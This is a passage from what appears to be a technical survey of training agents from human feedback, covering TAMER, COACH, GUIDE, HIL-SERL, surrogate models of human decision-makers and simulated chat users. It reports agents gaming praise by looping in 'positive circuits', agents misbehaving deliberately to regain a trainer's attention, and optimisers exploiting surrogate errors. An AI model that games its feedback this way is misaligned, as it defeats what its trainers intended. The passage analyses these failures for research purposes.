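TAMER handles this with an assumed probability distribution of reaction times. Each recent time step gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, which is the area under the distribution between the step's start and end. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, giving a density of 2.5 per second. If an approving press arrives just as a time step ends, the shares are as follows:

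| Time before the press | Car's action | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | left | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | left | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | right | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | right | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

For simplicity, let Ĥ hold one number per action, starting at 0, and let the press count as +1. The model predicted 0, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the value for "right" rises by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 and the value for "left" by 0.025. If the trainer was approving the move right, a quarter of the credit went to the wrong action. Over many presses this mostly averages out, because "left" will also occur shortly before presses of disapproval.

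Misassigned credit doesn't average out if the assumed delays are wrong. If a trainer takes 0.8 seconds to react and the window of assumed delays ends sooner, all the credit goes to actions that came after the one the trainer was judging. Researchers have used very different delays. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which replaces the simple model with a neural network that takes the screen as input, tried delays spread evenly from 0.28 to 4 seconds and a distribution concentrated below about a second. With the wide window, a step of 150 milliseconds would get only 4% of the credit for a trainer's button press. Deep TAMER's agents beat their trainers at the Atari game Bowling after seven minutes of training.

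### Feedback depends on how well the agent was doing

TAMER's Ĥ assumes that trainers give roughly the same feedback for the same action in the same state throughout training. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), where online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. After each move, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (lavish praise).

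The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the bad dog walked across the green squares, the alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants who had been watching a bad dog gave its first step an average of +9.8, while those who had been watching an alright dog gave the same step −18.3 and those who had been watching a good dog gave it −10.8. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because everybody had to respond after every move and the session was short.

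A model built to predict a fixed reward receives contradictory labels here. MacGlashan and colleagues also showed a subtler failure on a real robot. They trained a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses of approval, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward. A trainer who gives less praise once the robot has learned a behavior can therefore undo the training. For example, if the model predicts 4 for staying and 3 for driving, and the step size is 0.5, a single +1 lowers the prediction for staying to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, which is below the prediction for driving.

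### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed treating feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the current policy might choose. Suppose the dog's route across the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. If the dog nearly always crosses the green squares, V is about 0, so the detour has an advantage (Q − V) of +6. Once the dog reliably takes the best route, V is about 10 and the detour's advantage is −4. The best route's own advantage falls from +10 to 0 as the dog adopts it, which matches trainers' habit of praising less over time.

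The experiment's results match this only roughly. A dog that took the detour in all three rounds was behaving as usual, so the advantage of its first step should have been about zero. Participants gave it −18.3, the lowest score of the three groups, although the difference from the "good" group was not statistically significant. They may have been comparing the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with what they wanted it to do.

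The algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback f straight into a policy-gradient update with learning rate α:

Δθ = α · f · d log π(a | s; θ)/dθ

This is the score-function estimator with the trainer supplying the reward. The trainer also supplies the baseline, because someone who compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour has already subtracted the average. The robot that unlearned its lesson under TAMER would keep it here, since any positive f, however small, makes the action more likely.

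Leaving out the adaptation term is correct here, though it usually causes an error. Feedback for a given action changes with θ because the trainer's standard of comparison does. But the average advantage under the current policy is always zero, however good the agent is, so the full gradient of average feedback is also zero. The score-function term points towards better performance, but the adaptation term cancels it exactly, so an agent that followed both would learn nothing.

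The real-time version handles delay in its own way, matching each button press with the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier and applying it to older actions with decreasing weight. For the ordinary approval and disapproval buttons, the weight halves roughly every 0.45 seconds. For a +4 button, it falls so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still has 70% of the full weight, so the trainer can reward a whole sequence at once.

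One of the paper's co-authors used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills. The test shows that COACH can work on a robot that acts 30 times a second, but the trainer knew the algorithm and used the strategies it was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

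### Praise that rewards going in circles

People training agents tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked back at 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris and Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment in total, and one gave equal amounts of each. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise.

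This is a problem for agents that plan ahead. Suppose the goal is 19 steps away, and the trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and nothing for a step away. A discount factor of 0.99 means that a reward loses 1% of its value for each step the agent has to wait. Walking straight to the goal is worth 17.4, because the praise stops on arrival, while stepping forwards and backwards for ever is worth 50.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth more than the loop, at 8.6 compared with 5.3. Punishing each backward step with −1 would also fix the problem, since the loop would then be worth only about 0.5.

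Knox and Stone call a loop of behaviour that earns positive total feedback a positive circuit. They modelled the feedback of 19 Mountain Car trainers and had agents maximise the predicted feedback without discounting. All 19 agents performed as badly as possible, and the five whose behaviour the researchers examined were looping. In a separate experiment, people trained an agent live in a small maze. Their success fell steadily as the discount factor rose, and 86.6% of them had created at least one positive circuit.

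TAMER avoids the trap by looking only one step ahead, but its trainer has to teach every move. Knox and Stone instead returned the agent to the start when it reached the goal and let the praise continue to count. In the example, repeating the route is worth 100, twice as much as the loop. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 then learned successfully. They also coped better with changes to the maze, because they had learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. The method was less effective when the agent updated its estimates mainly for nearby states, as most algorithms do in large problems.

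COACH can have the same problem if the trainer doesn't give feedback as an advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered trainers who give an advantage, report the task's reward for each step, or mark each action right (1) or wrong (0). They showed that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, and proposed a corrected version, E-COACH. They proved that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent.

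However, their proof for right-or-wrong feedback adds up the marks over an endless sequence of steps, so it doesn't cover tasks that stop at a goal. In the 19-step example, the trainer marks every action correctly, but the agent still scores higher by going back and forth.

### Silence, fatigue and differences between trainers

Trainers tend to give less feedback as a session goes on, and they may be either satisfied or tired. Silence is evidence that the behaviour is right only if the trainer is satisfied, so the agent has to distinguish the two cases to learn from it. TAMER takes the cautious option of not updating when no feedback arrives. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments on what changes the amount of feedback people give. Knox's dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, describes agents that deliberately misbehave at chosen moments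 to see how trainers respond. Even if this wins back a trainer's attention, the agent has to take some bad actions to do it.

A trainer's silence can carry information even when fatigue isn't the cause. *Learning Something from Nothing* argues that agents should treat feedback, including its absence, as a category instead of a number, and should allow for different training strategies. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of right actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones. Silence then follows 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, so if right and wrong actions are equally common, 82% of the actions met with silence are wrong. If the trainer instead punishes most mistakes and rarely praises, silence usually means the action was right. An agent loses this evidence if it ignores silence, and draws the opposite conclusion from it if it assumes the wrong strategy.

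Some trainers also produce better agents than others. In Mountain Car, the agents of Knox and Stone's best five trainers beat both versions of an ordinary learning algorithm, while those of the worst five did somewhat worse than the stronger version. Part of this gap must be luck, because the researchers chose the two groups by their results. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

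### GUIDE: ten minutes of feedback, then an imitation of the trainer

Most early studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the system's designers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no prior knowledge of the tasks or algorithms. Participants trained agents in a bowling game, a maze with hidden treasure, and a game of hide-and-seek. They gave feedback by holding the mouse pointer higher or lower in a window, which produces a value at every step without repeated key presses.

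GUIDE adds this value to the game's own reward and trains the agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It also trains a neural network to predict the participant's feedback from the state and the action. After ten minutes the participant stops giving feedback, and the network provides it for another ten. The network is a human surrogate like TAMER's Ĥ, but it helps shape the reward instead of choosing the actions.

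In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback, and it reached the same level in half the time. In bowling there was little difference. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in the two harder games. The improved version backpropagates through its model of the trainer to choose among a continuous range of actions. Deep TAMER learns only from the person, while GUIDE also receives the game's reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the continuous feedback contributed.

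The game's reward may also have prevented loops. Each step in the treasure and hide-and-seek games subtracts 1 point, and feedback ranges from −1 to +1, so even an agent that receives full praise at every step can't raise its total by wandering around.

The evidence for the network that imitates the trainer is weaker. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which it gives sensible feedback on new situations, but they don't compare ten minutes of its feedback with ten more minutes of feedback from a real person. The network learns a fixed relationship between the agent's behaviour and the trainer's feedback while the agent is still poor, so it will probably go on praising behaviour that the real trainer would by then take for granted or criticise. GUIDE checks the network's predictions on a held-out fifth of the recorded rounds, but this can't reveal the problem because those rounds come from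 the same early period.

People giving continuous feedback still take time to react, so GUIDE assumes a constant delay of 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the other games. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves. Participants with faster reflexes trained better hide-and-seek agents, possibly because their feedback lined up better with the actions. Those who did well in tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes tended to train better agents overall. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to adjust the method to individual trainers.

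### Corrections in place of scores

A trainer can score an agent's action or correct it by showing a better one. If there are five possible actions, an agent told only that its choice was wrong still has four candidates, whereas a correction leaves one. The difference is greater for a robot arm whose movement command consists of six numbers. A score is a single number, so the agent needs several scored attempts to work out how to change all six, but one correction supplies them all. However, the trainer has to be able to do the task to give corrections. As Knox and Stone point out, people can often judge behaviour, such as helicopter flying, that they couldn't produce themselves.

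Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used human corrections to train real robot arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a handheld controller when it gets stuck or seems likely to fail. The reward comes from a classifier rather than the operator. Before the robot's training begins, the researchers train the classifier to recognise from camera images whether the task has succeeded, using about 1,200 labelled examples that take some five minutes to collect.

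HIL-SERL learns Q, the expected future reward for each action in each state, and can do so from recorded actions from any source, including the operator's. A score-function estimator couldn't easily use the operator's actions, because the robot's policy didn't choose them. In HIL-SERL, the policy shifts towards actions with a high Q, so it copies a correction only as far as the correction seems to lead to success.

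Luo and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger, which trains the robot to imitate demonstrations and corrections directly. Both methods had the same number of practice rounds and a similar number of interventions. Each success rate below comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time for HIL-SERL | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
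| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. Still, the gap is large, and HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all 12 skills in the study. Training them took nearly 24 hours in total, including automatic movements and computing time. The operator was in control for only part of that time, but somebody had to be there to step in. In the tasks for which the paper plots interventions, the operator no longer needed to intervene by the end of training.

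The robots trained with HIL-SERL were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for those trained to imitate people. Imitation reproduces the operator's hesitations, whereas HIL-SERL discounts later rewards, so the robot learns to finish sooner.

Corrections mattered most in precise assembly. Without corrections, even with 200 demonstrations, the success rate dropped to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard part, but it stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The researchers used only demonstrations for pulling a block from a Jenga tower with a whip, because the movement is too fast for anyone to correct.

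### Bias from intervening only in some states

Operators choose when to step in, so corrections are a skewed sample of the task. For example, a robot arm that should come down over the middle of a slot might sometimes drift to the right. If the operator intervenes only then, every correction is a push to the left. A robot that learns from these corrections alone may push left even when the arm is already over the middle.

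Treating every moment without an intervention as approval would supply the missing examples, but it would also approve mistakes that the operator missed or chose to allow. Luo and colleagues found that robots improve faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets them explore, so operators allow some of those mistakes deliberately. HIL-SERL also keeps the robot's own actions and evaluates them by whether the task succeeds, so it doesn't depend on interpreting the operator's inaction.

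Rescues by the operator create a different bias. Suppose a robot that has gripped a part badly can finish the task by itself 10% of the time. If the operator takes over 80% of the time and always succeeds, the recorded success rate after a bad grip is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%. An agent trained only on these outcomes would learn to treat a bad grip as a minor problem.

HIL-SERL's update for Q reduces this error by assuming that the robot's own policy will choose the next action. But early in training, the network has few examples of what the policy achieves from such states, and may generalise from the operator's successes. This is probably why Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long interventions that carry the task through to success. They found that these inflate estimates of Q and destabilise training. Shorter corrections return control to the robot and so provide evidence of what it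 can do next.

Rescues can also mislead developers. Luo and colleagues note that HG-DAgger's success rate during training probably overstates the robot's ability, because the operator helped with many of the successes. In the example, developers would see a success rate of 82% for a robot that succeeds 10% of the time without help.

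## Scatterplots and avatars trained through a model of the viewer

When the person in the middle has a decision to make, developers can train a model to produce the picture that the person looks at. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues did this in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2020), using scatterplots and a computer-generated face that gives advice on loans. The upstream component turns each case x, such as a loan application, into a short list of numbers z, and fixed software draws z as a picture. The person then chooses an action, such as approving the loan. There is no downstream component, because the loss compares the action directly with the right answer, such as whether the borrower repaid.

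The only evidence about a picture is what people decided after seeing it, because nobody rates the pictures the way a live trainer rates an agent's behaviour. Hilgard and colleagues therefore fit a surrogate model of the viewer to those decisions and backpropagate through it, which gives a separate slope for every number in z.

### Fitting, updating and asking again

Training repeats the following steps:

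1. Take a sample of training cases and compute z for each with the current upstream component.
2. Show people the resulting pictures and record their decisions.
3. Fit the surrogate, a small neural network, to predict the decision from z.
4. Freeze the surrogate and train the upstream component through it, so that the predicted decisions match the right answers.
5. Return to step 1 with the new pictures.

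Step 4 needs no people, so it can use every case with a known outcome. In later rounds of the loan study, people judged 200 loans per round, while training ran through batches of 30,000 loans up to 2,000 times, making up to 60 million queries to the surrogate.

The surrogate only has to be accurate for pictures like the current ones, because each update uses its slope there. The slope can be approximate, as long as following it lowers the real loss. But every update changes the pictures, and the surrogate has no data on the new ones.

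For example, suppose the face's expression can range from neutral (z = 0) to exaggerated (z = 1), and people decide correctly with probability 0.6 + 0.4z − 0.5z². Their accuracy peaks at 68% with the best expression, z = 0.4. If the first faces all lie between 0 and 0.2, a surrogate with the line 0.6 + 0.3z fits people's accuracy on them to within half a percentage point. Training that follows this line ends at z = 1, where the surrogate predicts 90% accuracy but people decide correctly only 50% of the time. If training instead moves z by at most 0.2 before collecting new decisions, the measured slope falls to 0.1 between 0.2 and 0.4, and to −0.1 between 0.4 and 0.6. Training then turns back and stays near the best expression.

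Hilgard and colleagues limited each move by stopping updates to the upstream component when the estimated uncertainty of the surrogate's predictions had doubled, or after 2,000 passes. The uncertainty limit only took effect in the first round. They also found that reusing decisions from the previous round helped early on.

*Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates* (Shirobokov, Kagan and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar loop to tune physics simulators. The method tries many settings in a small region around the current one, fits a surrogate to the results, takes one step and refits. This deliberate variation is an important difference from the method of Hilgard and colleagues, who show each case only with its current picture, so their surrogate has to learn its slopes by comparing different cases.

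### Scatterplots for twelve students

The first experiment used clouds of 40 points in three dimensions. Each cloud forms an X or an O when seen from one direction, but looks like noise from most others. The upstream component was a 3 × 2 matrix that projects the cloud onto a flat scatterplot. The surrogate was a small image-recognition network that divided the plot into a 6 × 6 grid.

Twelve computer science students each trained their own projection, labelling 15 plots per round as X or O. Their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. Practice explains little of this improvement. The students had already completed a training phase of up to five rounds, and when they started again with a new random projection, they did only 3% better than at the very beginning.

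Three quarters of the students reached 100% at some point, but this figure probably overstates how many had a perfect projection. The program ended as soon as a student scored 100%, and a student with a true accuracy of 90% has a 21% chance of labelling 15 plots correctly by luck.

The experiment also shows why a separate objective can fail. A machine classifier can be fully accurate on a projection that people can't read, so training for the classifier's accuracy would give no reason to change the projection. Some of the learned projections suited only one person. For example, a student who associated straight lines with the X could end up with a projection that merely lined up many of the points.

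### A face that gives advice on loans

The loan study used past loans from Lending Club, an online lender, about half of which had defaulted. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the main facts about each application along with a face. The instructions explained the face represented a computer assistant, not the applicant, but didn't say how to interpret it. Nine numbers controlled its expression, including happiness, trustworthiness and gaze direction.

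The published conference version counts about 5,000 decisions for training and evaluation, while another version by Hilgard and colleagues gives about 6,000. The accuracies are the same in both:

| What made the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People with the loan data only | 57.5% |
| People with the data and the trained face | 69% |
| People with the data and a machine's predicted probability | 70% |
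| The machine alone | 73% |

Before training, the random faces made people less accurate than those with no advice, so people were clearly paying attention to them. The trained face then raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. But showing people the machine's prediction worked about as well, and didn't require thousands of human decisions for training. The final test used 200 loans, so the one-point difference between the two is well within chance.

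Hilgard and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use a face differently from a prediction, rather than to beat the prediction. They expected Mechanical Turk workers, who aren't loan experts, to follow the prediction. In the face condition, 83% reported relying on the data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw a prediction. The face also conveyed more than "approve" or "deny", since accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces among loans for which the surrogate predicted the same decision. But some of this extra information came from a separate training objective. To stop the faces collapsing into two types, it rewarded faces from which another network could reconstruct the loan data.

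The surrogate in this study predicted decisions from the face alone, although people also saw the loan data, and this creates a credit assignment error. Suppose a smile raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, and good-looking data raises it by another 20. If the face currently smiles at exactly the loans whose data look good, people approve 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The surrogate attributes the whole 40-point difference to the smile. If training then makes the face smile at a loan with poor-looking data, the surrogate predicts a 70% chance of approval, but the real chance is 50%. The next round of decisions will reveal the error, but only after the upstream component has acted on it. Giving the surrogate the loan data would help only if its training data included some smiles at poor-looking loans, which is why varying the pictures deliberately is useful.

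### Simulated doctors with extra information

The third experiment involved no people. A simulated doctor estimates a patient's risk with help from a simple formula. The true risk is one point each for diabetes and cardiovascular disease, plus zero to three points for how long the patient waited before coming to hospital. Only the doctor knows the waiting time. The formula can use the two diseases, as well as race and income, which are correlated with the wait.

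A formula trained for its own accuracy gives weight to race and income because they partly stand in for the waiting time. The main simulated doctor is less likely to add the waiting time when the formula does this. Doctor and formula together classified 89.4% of patients correctly, barely more than the formula's 89.0% alone. Training the formula through a surrogate of the doctor removed the weight on race and income, so the doctor added the waiting time and accuracy reached 100%. With a doctor who always adds the waiting time, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 100%, because the original formula had caused double counting. Accuracy did not improve with a doctor who never adds it.

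The perfect scores depend on two advantages that a surrogate of a real doctor would not have. The surrogate received the true risk during training, and subtracting the two disease points from it gives the waiting time exactly. The surrogate's structure also closely resembled the simulated doctor's rule: the formula's score plus a waiting-time term that a switch turns on or off.

### Accurate predictions with the wrong slope

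A surrogate can predict responses well and still give a useless gradient. Suppose people decide correctly with probability 0.6 + 0.3z, for z between 0 and 1, and the surrogate predicts

0.6 + 0.3z + 0.01 sin(100z)

The error never exceeds 0.01, and the surrogate explains more than 99% of the variation in accuracy. But the derivative of the error is cos(100z), which ranges from −1 to 1, while the true slope is only 0.3, so the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign over 40% of the range. Training that starts from z = 0 and takes small steps stops at the first ripple, at about z = 0.019. The true accuracy there is 60.6% (the surrogate predicts 61.5%), whereas z = 1 would give 90%.

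Checking the surrogate's predictions wouldn't easily reveal this, because a developer would need about 9,600 responses to measure accuracy at a single z with a standard error of half a percentage point.

Small ripples like these trap training close to where it started. Larger errors outside the data do more damage because training moves towards pictures that the surrogate scores too highly, as with the exaggerated expression. The more freely the upstream component can vary its pictures, the more of these it can reach.

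One remedy is to fit the surrogate to differences as well as values. Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, penalise a surrogate when the difference between its predictions for two neighbouring inputs doesn't match the real difference. In the example, a peak and the next trough of the ripple are 0.031 apart. The true accuracy changes by 0.009 over that distance, while the ripple adds an error of 0.02, so a loss based on differences would penalise the ripple heavily. On a simulated network of oscillators, the method cut the gradient error by 20% to 27%. On an amplifier circuit design task, it did better after 50 steps than an ordinary surrogate did after 200.

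These tests used simulators, which give exact answers. People's yes-or-no responses are much noisier, and it would take about 5,400 pairs of them to reduce the standard error to the size of that 0.009 difference. Two other approaches are designed for small datasets that can't be extended, though neither can supply information about pictures that nobody has seen. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao and Nguyen, 2025) penalises sharpness in the surrogate and reports gains of up to 9.6%. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes training a surrogate's slopes on artificial functions before fine-tuning them on the real data.

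### Using the surrogate only to reduce noise

A developer can also avoid the bias altogether by keeping the score-function estimator and using the surrogate to make it less noisy. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, propose the estimate

[r − c(z)] · d log p(z; θ)/dθ + dc(z)/dθ

Here r is the observed reward and c(z) is the surrogate's prediction of it. Developers compute the last term by backpropagating through the surrogate and the sampled z. The score-function estimator and backpropagation both estimate the surrogate's gradient, and they agree on average. The formula subtracts the first estimate and adds the second, so the surrogate's contribution averages to zero however wrong its predictions are. Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate.

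In the earlier example with two displays, people are correct 80% of the time with A and 60% with B, and the true gradient is 0.2. Suppose a surrogate predicts 90% and 50%, so its gradient is 0.4. People do worse than predicted with A and better with B, so the term in square brackets contributes −0.2 on average, and the total is again 0.2.

The variance at θ = 0.5 is 0.80, the same as with a plain baseline, and even a perfect surrogate wouldn't lower it. With only two displays, a good baseline already removes all the noise from the choice of display. The remaining noise comes from people sometimes answering correctly and sometimes incorrectly after seeing the same display, which no surrogate can predict.

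A surrogate can help more when there are many possible messages with large effects. Grathwohl and colleagues' method solved two simple simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, in fewer than half as many attempts as a standard algorithm. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined this and similar methods on simulated robots. They found two serious errors in the code that Grathwohl and colleagues had used for continuous movements. After correcting the errors, they saw no improvement over an ordinary baseline. In these tasks, little of the noise came from the choice of a single action.

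Human decisions are probably similar. If the choice of face could vary the chance of a correct loan decision between 55% and 75%, it would account for at most about 4% of the variance in the reward. The rest would come from the randomness of a single right or wrong answer, so even a perfect surrogate would save very few responses.

The guarantee also requires several conditions:

- The upstream component has to sample its message from a known distribution. Hilgard and colleagues' network always draws the same face for the same loan, so it would need to add random variation.
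- Developers need fresh responses for every update.
- The reward must not depend directly on θ. Otherwise the estimate still leaves out the adaptation term.
- Developers must not fit the surrogate to a batch of responses and then use it to correct the same batch. A surrogate that has memorised the batch makes r − c(z) zero in every trial, leaving only its own slope, with all of its bias. Tucker and colleagues found a version of this problem in another group's published code.

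### When a wrong model is good enough

Removing all bias isn't always worth collecting the extra responses. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies developers who use a simplified model of how data react to a deployed system. They try a wide range of parameter settings, fit the model to the resulting data, and choose the setting that is best according to the fitted model.

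Their paper gives an example where predicting an event makes it more likely. Suppose the model predicts an event with probability θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ². The developers wrongly assume a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With plenty of data from values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate β = 0.325 and choose θ = 0.96, which gives an average squared error of 0.117. Ordinary retraining settles at θ = 0.74, with an error of 0.194, and the true optimum, θ = 1, has an error of 0.100. The straight-line model therefore achieves most of the possible improvement over retraining, even though it is wrong.

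Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen setting is worse than the true optimum by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap between the true loss and the loss under the best version of the model, and more data can't reduce it. The statistical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n responses. For comparison, they cite a model-free search method whose error shrinks as n to the power −1/(d + 1), where d is the number of parameters. With nine parameters, halving the statistical error of the model takes four times as much data, whereas halving the error of the model-free search takes about 1,000 times as much. The model-free method still wins eventually, since its error keeps falling while the model's levels off. (The score-function estimator isn't covered by this comparison. It follows a local slope and doesn't promise to find the best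 setting overall.)

The bound also shows that the ripple harms only a method that follows slopes. The surrogate in that example is wrong by at most 0.01, so the z with the highest prediction in the whole range has a true accuracy within 0.02 of the best. That z is 0.96, with a true accuracy of 88.8%, whereas the method that follows slopes stops at 60.6%. Searching the whole range is easy with one number but impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters.

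The assumptions also require the gap to be small for every setting the developers might choose, whereas Hilgard and colleagues' surrogate is meant to be accurate only near the current pictures. In the example of the exaggerated expression, the line was off by 0.4 at z = 1, which makes the bound useless. The settings tried must be varied enough to show how the data depend on them, and the fitting problem must be well behaved, which is easier to ensure for a model with a few parameters than for a neural network. Lin and Zrnic tested the method only in simulations. They also warn that a coarse model may misrepresent some demographic groups, and an average over everyone could hide such an error.

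### Assuming that the viewer doesn't change

Hilgard and colleagues assume that the mapping from picture to decision is fixed. They say that if people adapt to a picture, the mapping can represent how they respond once they have finished adapting. But the loan study didn't measure responses after adaptation. It recruited new participants in every round, partly to prevent learning from affecting the results, and each person judged 40 loans.

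Using new participants in each round makes the rounds easier to compare, since rising accuracy can't come from the same people getting more practice. But it also trains the face to suit newcomers. Suppose people decide correctly 70% of the time with an obvious smile or frown, however long they use it. With a subtler face that conveys more about the loan, they start at 65% and reach 80% after a week. Training on new participants would favor the obvious face, although a loan officer who used the system every day would do better with the subtle one.

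New participants don't guarantee a fixed mapping either. Mechanical Turk's workforce changes over time, and Hilgard and colleagues warn that if the groups in different rounds behave differently, training may settle on pictures that don't suit future users. Also fitting the surrogate to the previous round's decisions makes it less noisy but mixes the two groups' habits.

The approach Lin and Zrnic study could include adaptation, because it models how the data depend on the deployed system and not just on an individual picture. Developers would have to keep each version in use until people had adapted to it, and only then collect data. For the face, that could mean having the same loan officers use each version for weeks, instead of running a single session with strangers.

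## Chat assistants trained with simulated users

A user simulator for training a chat assistant has to carry on a whole conversation, because a user replies several times and each reply depends on what the assistant has just written. In the loan study, each person looked at a face and made one decision per loan. Here the assistant is the upstream component, and another language model, called the judge, often supplies the reward. Cursor can train on live users instead, but few other developers have enough of them.

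### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. As Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out, the user of a chat assistant plays this role. The state is the conversation so far, the assistant's reply is the action, and the user's next message completes the new state. With u for the user's messages and a for the assistant's, the probability of a conversation is

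P(conversation) = Π P_user(u_t | earlier messages) · P_assistant(a_t | earlier messages, u_t; θ)

The score-function estimator needs the derivative of the logarithm of this product. The user's factors don't contain θ, so only the assistant's remain:

d log P(conversation)/dθ = Σ d log P_assistant(a_t | earlier messages, u_t; θ)/dθ

Training needs the simulator's messages but not its derivatives, so errors in the derivatives can't affect it as they could with the pictures. The bias comes from averaging over conversations with the simulator instead of conversations with people.

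Suppose a user makes a vague request. If the assistant writes a draft immediately, the result scores 6 out of 10. If it asks a question first, the result scores 9 when the user gives a useful answer and 4 when the user doesn't. With a simulated user who answers usefully 90% of the time, asking scores 8.5 on average, so training teaches the assistant to ask. If real people answer usefully only 30% of the time, asking scores 5.5 on average, which is worse than writing a draft immediately. Training on more conversations from the same simulator would only reinforce the habit of asking.

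### Giving an early question credit for a later result

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, use a simulator to work out how much each reply contributes to the rest of the conversation. Their method scores a reply as follows:

1. Start from the conversation so far and add the reply.
2. Let the simulator and the assistant continue for up to two more turns, and do this three times.
3. Score each of the three continued conversations and average the scores.

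Training then favours replies with higher average scores. The score has three parts: how well the result matches a known solution, a penalty for length, and a judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was. For code and mathematics, the length penalty is 0.5 for a conversation of 1,000 tokens and has a maximum of 1.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes complete code, but the code also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM asks about such choices first. A judge that sees only the immediate reply rates the complete code higher, while a comparison with the known solution gives both replies zero, because one is wrong and the other contains no code. Scoring the replies by looking two turns ahead gives the question a much higher score, because the user's answer leads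 to correct code.

Comparing alternative replies from the same point in a conversation also assigns credit better than multiplying one final reward by the terms for every message. The replies share the same history, so any lasting difference between their average rewards comes from the reply and its consequences. This requires a simulator, because a real person can't return to the same point three times without remembering the earlier attempts.

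In simulated tests on documents, code and mathematics, CollabLLM's task scores were on average 18.5% higher than the best baseline's. This figure is relative, so the rise in mathematics accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5% counts as a 32% improvement.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Workers exchanged at least eight messages with their assistant. Those using CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model, and 15.6% less than those using the model instructed to ask questions.

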